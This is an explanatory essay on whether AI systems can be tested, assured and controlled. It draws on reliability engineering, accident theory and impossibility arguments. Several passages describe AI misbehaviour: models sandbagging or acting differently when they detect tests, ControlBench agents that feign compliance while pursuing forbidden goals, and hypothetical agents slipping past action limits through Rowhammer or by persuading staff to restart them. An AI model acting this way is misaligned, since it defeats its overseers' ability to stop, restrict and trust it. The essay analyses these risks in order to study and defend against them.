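### When tests don't resemble use

The 3/T limit applies only to conditions like those of the test. For example, a million successful stops on dry roads are weak evidence of how a car's brakes will perform on ice. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that the test cases must be statistically representative of real use.

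Nobody knows in advance how people will use a general-purpose agent, and some users will look for inputs that make it fail. A failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary requests can occur a thousand times in an afternoon after someone finds the wording that triggers it and posts it online.

A system that behaves differently when people test it causes a worse problem. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a trained model might acquire similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect.

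Suppose a model can recognize one in ten real tasks as not being a test. A clean test record then puts an upper limit on its failure rate only for the tasks it can't tell from tests. It could fail every task it does recognize, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 10% no matter how many tests it passes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between test and deployment the "transport assumption", and they acknowledge that the test does not check it.

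Better tests can reduce this difficulty, although better statistics can't remove it. Kaur gives the example of a hypothetical attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. One failed attack of this kind provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to standard prompts about a rare harm. But testers need to know which failure they are looking for and have grounds for believing that the attack separates safe models from unsafe ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for estimating the chance of failures that testers have not yet seen. The method treats all failures alike, however harmful they are, so it can't deal with one that is very unlikely and very destructive.

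Measuring software reliability can still be useful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people kept saying they had set a fixed numerical limit on reliability claims, when they had only shown how much testing a given claim requires. A company that accepts one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 representative tests, which is quite feasible.

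### Understanding the parts that matter

Regulators do approve airliners, and airliners are extremely safe. So they must be relying on something besides tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain how engineers establish assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has a required property. Engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and write requirements that would prevent each one. They show that the design meets the requirements and that the code matches the design, and they check that nothing else in the code could do damage. They set all this out in an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim.

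Such work makes each hour of testing stronger evidence. If it leaves the engineers 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, then n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. An observer with no other knowledge could expect only n. The engineers also don't have to establish confidence for the fleet's whole life at once. For the first year, with few aircraft flying, they might need confidence in 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of failure-free tests would provide. The first year's flying then counts as evidence for the second. The drawback is that some of the evidence comes from early flights with passengers aboard.

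Conventional assurance depends on near-complete understanding of the critical parts, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. Without that understanding, engineers lack the initial confidence that would make a feasible amount of testing sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend trusting the trained parts as little as possible and having simpler, conventionally built components check what those parts do and take over when necessary.

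This works well for a drone that has to stay within a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can detect when the drone is about to leave the block and turn it back, so nobody has to understand the AI that flies it the rest of the time.

A guard works less well if it also needs AI to detect the danger. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard relying on the software's output would have let the car drive on. One with simpler sensors and an emergency brake would be easier to verify, but it would brake abruptly and miss some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining several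 kinds of guard and, where possible, making the task easier, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

They are more pessimistic about large language models, because the hazards depend on what each customer does with the model. For example, when someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, a guard may not be able to distinguish an attempt to improve their English from plagiarism.

Patients do trust surgeons without understanding their neurons, but people have long experience of how surgeons go wrong, and a surgeon with an odd blind spot harms only their own patients, whereas every copy of a model has the same blind spot. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many uses of AI don't need the assurance that aircraft need. They also welcome attempts to gain confidence in the trained parts directly, but don't think anyone has yet succeeded to the standard that critical systems require.

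### Accidents in which the parts work

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however good their parts and operators are. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the way the system is built, not that they happen often.

Perrow looked at complex interaction and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly that there is no slack and little chance to intervene. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so staff have time to fix a timetabling mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station has both properties, so small faults can combine faster than anyone can understand them.

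Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. A reading from another instrument led them to think there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

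Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with 27 programs, took a different approach in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treating safety as a problem of control. Every system has limits it must stay within, and controllers, including software, operators, managers and regulators, are supposed to keep it there. Each controller acts on some picture of the thing it controls. When the picture is wrong, a controller can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause an accident. This is probably how NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999. As the legs unfolded, a jolt produced the signal that normally meant touchdown, and the software responded as designed by shutting off the engines, about 40 metres above the ground.

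The two 737 MAX crashes are a good test of both theories. The aircraft's engines were bigger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the nose's angle, and if that reading stayed wrong, it would push the nose down repeatedly. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control.

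Much of this fits Perrow's account. One bad sensor set off false warnings about stalling, airspeed and altitude while MCAS was moving the nose, and the pilots had a few minutes at low altitude to work out that these had a single cause. In the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, the crew cut the power to the motor MCAS was using, as Boeing had advised after the first. This stopped MCAS but did not give them back control, because the aircraft was by then flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

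The crashes were avoidable, though. The aircraft already carried a second sensor, and Boeing eventually fixed MCAS by comparing the two sensors, letting it act only once each time it was triggered, and limiting its strength so that pilots could always overcome it. Leveson's approach explains more here because it focuses on what each controller had wrong.

| Controller | What it acted on | What was true |
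|---|---|---|
| MCAS | A reading that the nose was dangerously high | The sensor was faulty |
| Lion Air pilots | Manuals that did not mention MCAS | MCAS was repeatedly pushing the nose down |
| Boeing's engineers | An assumption that pilots would respond correctly within seconds | The pilots faced several alarms at once |
| Regulators who reviewed its safety | An early description of a weaker MCAS | Boeing had made it about four times stronger and extended it to low speeds |

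MCAS did what its specification required, so counting departures from the specification would have missed the problem. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots coped when MCAS moved the nose, but American accident investigators found that it had not simulated the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS and all the accompanying alarms together. After the first crash, the regulator estimated that without a repair about 15 more crashes would occur over the life of the fleet, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

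An AI agent can be both complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because it acts without waiting for approval, across programs whose owners never expected them to interact. Perrow would advise loosening the coupling, for example by holding large payments for a day, and Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend keeping AI out of tightly coupled, complex settings. However, Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure either property, and he did not count some of the best-known disasters, such as the chemical leak at Bhopal, as normal accidents. Leveson's method gives engineers more to do, because they can ask what the agent, its user, its developer and the regulator each assume, and how each would find out if an assumption were false.

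### Organisations that seldom fail

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with hardly any serious accidents. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how they do it. The researchers observed American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations.

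On an aircraft carrier, planes land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck, surrounded by fuel and weapons, with a crew whose average age is about 20. The researchers found that crews trained constantly, had several people watch every critical step, and treated small mistakes as warnings. Orders came down the ranks in routine work, but in an emergency even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. In one well-known story, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Airborne planes had to land ashore until the crew found it, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

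This is a serious reply to Perrow, who doubted that any organisation could be both strict enough for tight coupling and flexible enough to handle complex surprises. It also supports the claim that people can control dangerous technology they don't fully understand, if they work hard enough at it.

Scott Sagan tested the reply on American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident and so looked like another success. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he described many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. A faulty circuit at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for war, and pilots were heading for take-off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer stopped them. An outsider who saw only that there had been no accidents would have mistaken luck for control.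 Leveson has also objected that some of the organisations in the Berkeley studies had simpler problems than those Perrow described. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft miles apart so that one error does not immediately lead to another.

AI companies could copy some of these habits, especially rewarding people who report their own mistakes. But carrier crews have practised the same operations for decades with equipment that changes slowly, while a leading AI company may replace its main model several times a year. The Berkeley researchers also knew which organisations to study because they already had long records, and a company can't gain that kind of record by promising to behave like a carrier crew.

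### Whether agents yield when told to stop

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, argue that developers should treat controllability as a goal separate from alignment. They use the term more strictly than usual, to mean that people can stop, redirect or restrict a running system without making it useless the rest of the time.

To test whether AI agents stay within limits, researchers built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks in six categories, including breaking into systems, evading rules and stealing hidden instructions. Each task gives an agent a goal and a condition that should stop or restrict it, and the agent fails if it carries on regardless. The researchers ran the tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the underlying model.

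The agent failed to yield in 63% of the tasks, compared with 58% when it had a set of publicly available safety add-ons and 59% when a system chose its skills automatically. On tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the failure rate was at least 90% in all three set-ups. Often the agent acknowledged the restriction and added some cautious wording, which made it sound more obedient than it was, but kept working towards the forbidden goal by another route.

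The 63% comes from tasks that the researchers generated with techniques for getting round safety rules and then selected because they posed a real conflict, so it doesn't estimate how often agents disobey in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models. More importantly, the stop conditions were part of the written task, so the benchmark mostly measures whether an agent obeys an instruction, not whether an operator could cut off its access or shut down the computer it runs on. For similar reasons, Li and colleagues want a separate layer of software to enforce restrictions whether or not the model cooperates. They have not built such a system, and their results don't show that it would work.

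They also argue that, although a well-aligned model might yield anyway, people most need to stop a system when its alignment has turned out to be worse than expected. The add-ons they tested were a plausible safeguard that anyone could install, and they learned only by measuring that the add-ons changed the outcome in about 45 of 900 tasks.

### Who has to prove what

The 3/T limit is an upper limit. A thousand hours without failure is consistent with a system that will fail tomorrow and with one that is perfect. So the argument doesn't support the claim that advanced AI can't be controlled. That claim is about what is possible, and it needs a different kind of argument, such as a proof of impossibility.

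The argument does establish that anyone who wants others to depend on an AI system has to produce evidence that people can control it. People also built the 737 MAX and the Mars lander, so having built a system isn't enough to show control. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) calls for developers of all critical software to offer direct evidence about the product, not merely show that they followed approved practices. A claim of control also has to be specific because, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says, no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For example, a sceptic can check the claim that an operator can halt any payment run within ten seconds, including when the agent has started other programs, whereas "our agent is under control" is too vague to test.

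How much evidence is enough depends on what could go wrong. A chatbot that suggests recipes needs very little, while for the most dangerous uses the evidence may not exist. Littlewood and Strigini criticise aviation authorities for demanding an extremely low failure rate and then, because nobody could demonstrate it for software, approving the software on other grounds. They contrast this with guidance for British nuclear power stations, under which engineers had to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it seemed, and make the rest of the plant safe despite those failures. Similarly, a company that can show only that its agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks could assume that it fails that often and limit its permissions accordingly.

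## The view that sufficiently advanced AI cannot be controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Testing can't show that control is impossible, so he looks for proof. By "impossible" he means that a mathematical proof rules it out, rather than "I can't see any way to do that", a distinction he quotes from Yudkowsky. He also complains that safety researchers are working on AI control before anyone has checked that the problem has a solution, which computer scientists normally do before spending years on a problem.

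He accepts that people can fully control some AI, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects people will eventually have to face it.

### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" The car's response depends on the kind of control people have over it.

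| Kind of control | What the car does | Yampolskiy's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Literal obedience is unsafe, and no system can obey every order |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder | It trades some control for some safety and guarantees neither |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | The same trade, with more left to the machine |
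| Delegated | Drives to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would do the passenger good | The machine is in charge |

His proof against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it means obeying it. So no system can carry out every order that a person could put into words. The same is true of soldiers, and armies still function. If a car responds to a contradictory order by pulling over and asking what the passenger meant, it hasn't lost any ability that anyone needed. The paradox also doesn't affect controls that don't take verbal orders, such as a brake pedal.

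He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since its advice would be of little use otherwise. But a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still give useful advice, because she knows more medicine. He also objects, more convincingly, that someone who lets a machine decide everything has given up control even if the machine decides well.

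Yampolskiy also points out that human control isn't safe in itself, because some people will give malicious orders. An AI that obeys everyone will obey criminals, but giving it the ability to refuse them means it could refuse other people too. Banks and armies have always faced this conflict, and they manage it by deciding who can give which orders. Yampolskiy proves that people can't have both complete safety and complete control with 100% certainty, but he needs further arguments to show that they can't have enough of both.

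### The comparison with a perpetual motion machine

Yampolskiy often compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the steps of this argument from his interview on Lex Fridman's podcast and label each by type. They did not judge whether the steps are true.

| Premise | Type |
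|---|---|
| A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible | Fact |
| Controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine | Definition |
| AI systems will keep improving, come to modify themselves, and interact with malicious people | Forecast |
| With a risk to humanity's existence, there is no second chance | Fact |
| Guaranteeing permanent safety means making the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more | Cause and effect |
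| Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely (unstated in the interview) | Fact |
| Formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) can approach 100% certainty but never reach it | Fact |
| A system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, so guarantees about it lapse | Cause and effect |

The label "fact" means only that the speaker presents the claim as one. For example, the claim that there will be no second chance is about a disaster that hasn't happened, and LeCun would deny it. Koçak and colleagues compared the two men's interviews and found that both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI could do at the time. The men disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

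This argument depends mostly on its definition, which is its weakest part. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate conservation of energy, but no law of nature forbids a program without dangerous faults. Nobody has yet kept complex software free of bugs, which is a good reason for pessimism, but this doesn't prove it impossible, just as the failed flying machines before 1903 didn't prove that powered flight was impossible. Permanent safety also doesn't require the absence of all bugs, since most bugs, such as a misspelt menu, could never hurt anyone.

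A more convincing version of the comparison uses probability. If an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of avoiding one is about 90% over a century and about 37% over a thousand years. Any constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain in the end. But the risk need not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and people halve it every year, the total risk over all future time is less than 2%. So permanent safety is mathematically possible if people can keep reducing the risk, although this would be very hard if the systems were getting more capable every year.

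### Why no procedure can check every program

The mathematical part of the case goes back to Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose somebody had written a checker that always predicts correctly whether a program will finish or run forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will finish, the program runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, the program finishes. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

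Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use this result to show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm always says correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
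3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T finishes. So it harms people if and only if T finishes.
4. Running Harm on the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes. But no procedure can do this for every T, so Harm can't exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result about harm to any property that concerns what programs do and that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it never outputs the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which can be checked by counting.

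Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program and that its input may be as complicated as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, nobody could compute whether to let it act.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of how hard it can be to certify even one program as safe. The program checks even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, but Pérez-Acle listed it as unproved in November 2026. Anyone who could certify that the program will never open the safe would have proved the conjecture. Running the program would show that it is unsafe if the safe opened, but the question would remain undecided if the safe were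 still shut after a million steps.

### Proving something about one program

All these theorems are about procedures that have to work for every program. A month after the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers can write a particular program so that they can prove what they need to know about it, without being able to judge arbitrary programs.

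For example, here is a program that runs an AI agent:

1. Set a counter to 0.
2. If the counter has reached 1,000, stop.
3. Let the agent take one action, with a time limit of one minute.
4. Add 1 to the counter and go back to line 2.

This program certainly halts. The counter goes up by one on each loop, so the agent gets at most 1,000 actions, which take less than 17 hours. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent is, how intelligent it is or what it wants, and it holds even if nobody understands the agent's weights. It requires only that the time limit works and that nothing except line 4 can change the counter.

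Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, recommend limits of this kind. Language models already have one, because developers cap the length of each answer. But a model is no longer guaranteed to halt when somebody runs it in a loop as an agent, unless the loop has a limit too. They also stress that a program that always halts isn't necessarily aligned. Such a program can do a lot of damage in 1,000 actions, but people can, in principle, check everything it might do.

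A check that is possible in principle may be infeasible in practice. A model that takes a 300-bit input, about the length of a short sentence, has 2³⁰⁰ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle proves that every rule can be checked if programs have a time limit, but that any checker that is always right must, for some programs, run for nearly as long as the limit. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any that breaks the rules with a harmless one. This takes far less computation, but somebody still has to write rules that capture what people care about.

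Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program. It can be enough to admit only programs on a checkable list, provided the list includes everything the gatekeeper must let through and nothing it must refuse. This would also turn away a few harmless programs. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are not typical and come mostly from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is only partly comforting, since a superintelligence that wanted to get past a checker could write such a program.

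Yampolskiy acknowledges the reply that people can prove things about particular programs, but he thinks it fails in practice. He compares the 10,000 or so people who attended a leading AI conference with the 100 or so at its safety workshop. Even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he reckons, there is at most about a 9% chance that they will build the first general AI. Otherwise people will have to deal with an arbitrary one. The calculation is crude, and it uses "arbitrary" to mean carelessly built, whereas Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for every program. A carelessly built system is still one particular system, and the theorem doesn't rule out proving things about it. But he is right that developers don't design today's leading models to make proofs easy. Those models have billions of unreadable weights, which make proofs difficult. Engineers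 may learn to read the weights or to do without them, but they will never get around Turing's proof.

One recent argument for impossibility concerns systems that rewrite themselves. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concedes that people can, in principle, check a single fixed, finite system. It then uses Rice's theorem to argue that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every system whether it will remain safe after its next modification. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety.

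That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. An agent could rewrite itself every day and still remain inside the program with the counter, which would stop every version after 1,000 actions. Developers could also keep each new version switched off until somebody proved it was safe. They would have to reject some safe versions for lack of a proof, which could slow them down a great deal. Gumbau Mezquita would probably reply that a system under such restrictions is no longer fully general. If so, he has shown that safety requires giving up some generality, which people may be willing to do.

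### Ashby's law and the less capable overseer

Another argument for impossibility doesn't depend on computability. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. He used "disturbance" for anything that could push a system away from the desired result. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. With D possible disturbances and R possible responses, the regulator can't reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, there will be at least 4 outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs 12 responses, one for each disturbance. Chin and colleagues apply this result, the law of requisite variety, to control in general.

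Yampolskiy takes the law as evidence that people can't control superintelligence, because a system much cleverer than its overseers can do more things than they can counter. He also cites Roger Conant and Ashby's later theorem that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people can't regulate a mind far superior to their own because they can't model it.

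However, the law applies only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes when they meet the same response. Many safeguards are useful because they produce the same outcome for many different disturbances. A zookeeper can't match a tiger move for move, but a fence deals with nearly all of the tiger's moves in the same way. A power switch does the same for a computer, provided that people can reach it and the system has no incentive or means to stop them from using it.

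People can also reduce the number of disturbances. If an agent can send any sum to any account, its overseer has to be ready for millions of different payments. The overseer has far fewer to prepare for if the bank only lets the agent pay 40 approved suppliers, up to a fixed amount each. Yampolskiy himself once proposed limiting a confined AI to yes-or-no answers. So Ashby's law doesn't imply that a less capable overseer must fail.

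The law does show that restricting an AI's actions makes it less useful. Yampolskiy argues that a general intelligence needs a wide range of possible actions to deal with the real world, so people can't narrow the range and keep the full benefit. The agent with 40 approved suppliers can't hire an emergency plumber who isn't on the list. Restrictions may also leave more variety than they seem to. Even a series of 20 yes-or-no answers has more than a million possible combinations, and an AI that is only allowed to write text can still try to persuade its readers.

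### Adequate control and particular flaws

Ashby also noticed that a regulator that reacts to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat turns on the heating only after the room has cooled a little, so if it kept the temperature perfectly constant it would have no information to act on. It can still keep a house warm. Several of the other results that Yampolskiy collects also rule out perfection without ruling out useful performance. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy all of a few reasonable conditions, but some electoral systems are still better than others.

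Yampolskiy answers that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He is right to demand much more of a superintelligence than of a thermostat. But a standard that rejects both a one-in-ten risk of extinction and a one-in-a-billion risk gives nobody a reason to prefer the smaller one. The more serious difficulty is that, as with aircraft software, nobody could establish a risk as small as one in a billion by testing alone.

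Formal verification may help here. In 2009 Australian researchers finished proving that the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, did what its specification required. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. Alfonseca and colleagues think such methods suit only restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and can't handle a machine whose input is the whole world. They may well be right about the machine itself, but engineers can verify a simple guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, such as one that blocks payments above a limit.

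Verification can also help overseers who are less capable than the AI, because checking each step of a finished proof is mechanical even when finding the proof takes genius. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro therefore suggest that people could have a powerful AI they don't trust write both a program and a proof that the program is safe. People would need to trust only the specification and a simple proof checker, since a checker that works correctly rejects a false proof no matter how intelligent the AI that wrote it is.

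The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, agrees with much of Yampolskiy's assessment. He calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable" and asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict. He therefore argues that governments should require extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. Meanwhile, he wants companies to build "Tool AI", which may be very capable but doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. On this view, whether AI stays controllable depends partly on which systems people choose to build.

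Pessimists often also assume that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to critical powers, and that a superintelligence will find it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) calls this the "universal exploitability premise". Luuk admits that if the premise is true, restrictions are futile in the end and only alignment can help, but he denies that it follows from superintelligence. To escape, the AI would need a flaw to exist, the information and access to exploit it, and enough time to do so before people respond. Each of these depends on how engineers built the particular system. Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker guess a random 20-digit code any faster, though it does make the attacker more likely to notice a flaw that the engineers overlooked.

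Luuk also simulated agents searching for new capabilities. In a purely digital setting without safeguards, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When he added steps that required slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. He assumed that the agents can't bypass these steps, so the result shows only how much barriers help if they hold. He concedes that protection is weaker in purely digital settings, where an agent may get round a barrier before anyone can react, and he recommends physical keys and approval by more than one person for critical actions. His argument doesn't establish whether a given design has a fatal flaw, so its engineers have to examine it to find out.

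### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a program applies to a mathematical description of it. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth sent a colleague some code and warned that it might contain bugs, since he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

The description usually assumes that the hardware works. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now called Rowhammer. The proof that the counter program halts is valid, but it assumes that only line 4 changes the number in memory. An agent that could use Rowhammer to change that number might keep going past 1,000.

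A proof can also cover the wrong property. Researchers had proved the security of a key exchange used in WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi networks. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke into WPA2 connections by tricking devices into reinstalling an old key. Their attack didn't contradict the proofs, which showed that the key stayed secret but didn't cover when a device should install it.

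Most kinds of harm have no mathematical description. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by assuming that the programming language contains a command that harms people. Real programs have commands that send a message or move money, and whether these harm anyone depends on who receives the message and whose money it is. Engineers can prove that an agent never makes a payment over £10,000 without a signature, but the agent could still make eleven payments of £9,000 to the same fraudster. Similarly, an agent that stops after 1,000 actions might use the twelfth to send an email that persuades an employee to start it again.

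## The view that technical and physical limits keep AI under human control

Yampolskiy's argument is about a machine that can already do a great deal in the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think people can keep AI from gaining that much power. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and think people can stay in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. Unlike LeCun's argument, theirs doesn't depend on a new kind of machine. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely.

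### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They divide the fear of losing control into two steps: more capable AI systems gain more power, and then powerful systems escape control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that a powerful AI has good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep a capable AI from becoming powerful, much as guards who hold the keys can confine a prisoner far cleverer than they are.

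Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be more intelligent than people who use AI. They argue that humans today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of better knowledge and tools, and that AI is one more tool. They concede that in chess a person paired with a computer can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests, but they put this down to speed and say that few real tasks are like chess. When a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with narrow tools and leave people in charge of the plant.

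People could still choose to give AI systems more control. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will be slow to do so, because an AI system has to prove itself in minor work before anyone trusts it with more. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, for example, its owners would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also think careless companies do worse in the market, and give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of four large companies, became the leader. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was closing down by 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

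Four companies are a small sample, and the essay itself contains a counterexample. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. So the tool did prove itself in minor work before hospitals trusted it with patients. A system that recognises when it is being tested could pass in the same way, though Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

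Companies also hand over power because it is useful. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's safety measures, OpenAI's staff use new models in their daily work before the public can. At that stage a model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before this stage, which it describes as a major change in risk. Armies may feel even more pressure to hand over power, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

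### The tools of control

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. At one extreme, developers align a model and leave the safety decisions to it. At the other, a person approves every action. This is so slow that either the person starts approving everything without looking or the company loses business to a less careful rival. Engineers have many tools in between, most of them older than modern AI. The table applies some of them to the agent that pays a company's bills.

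| Tool | How it works | The bill-paying agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | A malfunction puts the system into a safe state | Payments stop if the fraud checker goes offline | Suppliers go unpaid |
| Circuit breaker | The system stops automatically when it crosses a limit | Spending over £50,000 in an hour halts all payments | Someone steals £1,000 a day |
| Least privilege | The system gets only the access it needs | It can pay approved suppliers but can't add new ones | It pays an approved supplier twice |
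| Reversible actions | People can undo what the system does | Each payment waits a day before it leaves the bank | Nobody looks during that day |
| Audit | Somebody checks the system before use and at intervals | An accountant examines a sample of payments every quarter | The money has gone by the time of the audit |

Circuit breakers already work on stock exchanges. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators then introduced trading pauses for any share whose price moved too far in five minutes. They didn't have to understand every trading program or know what its owner intended.

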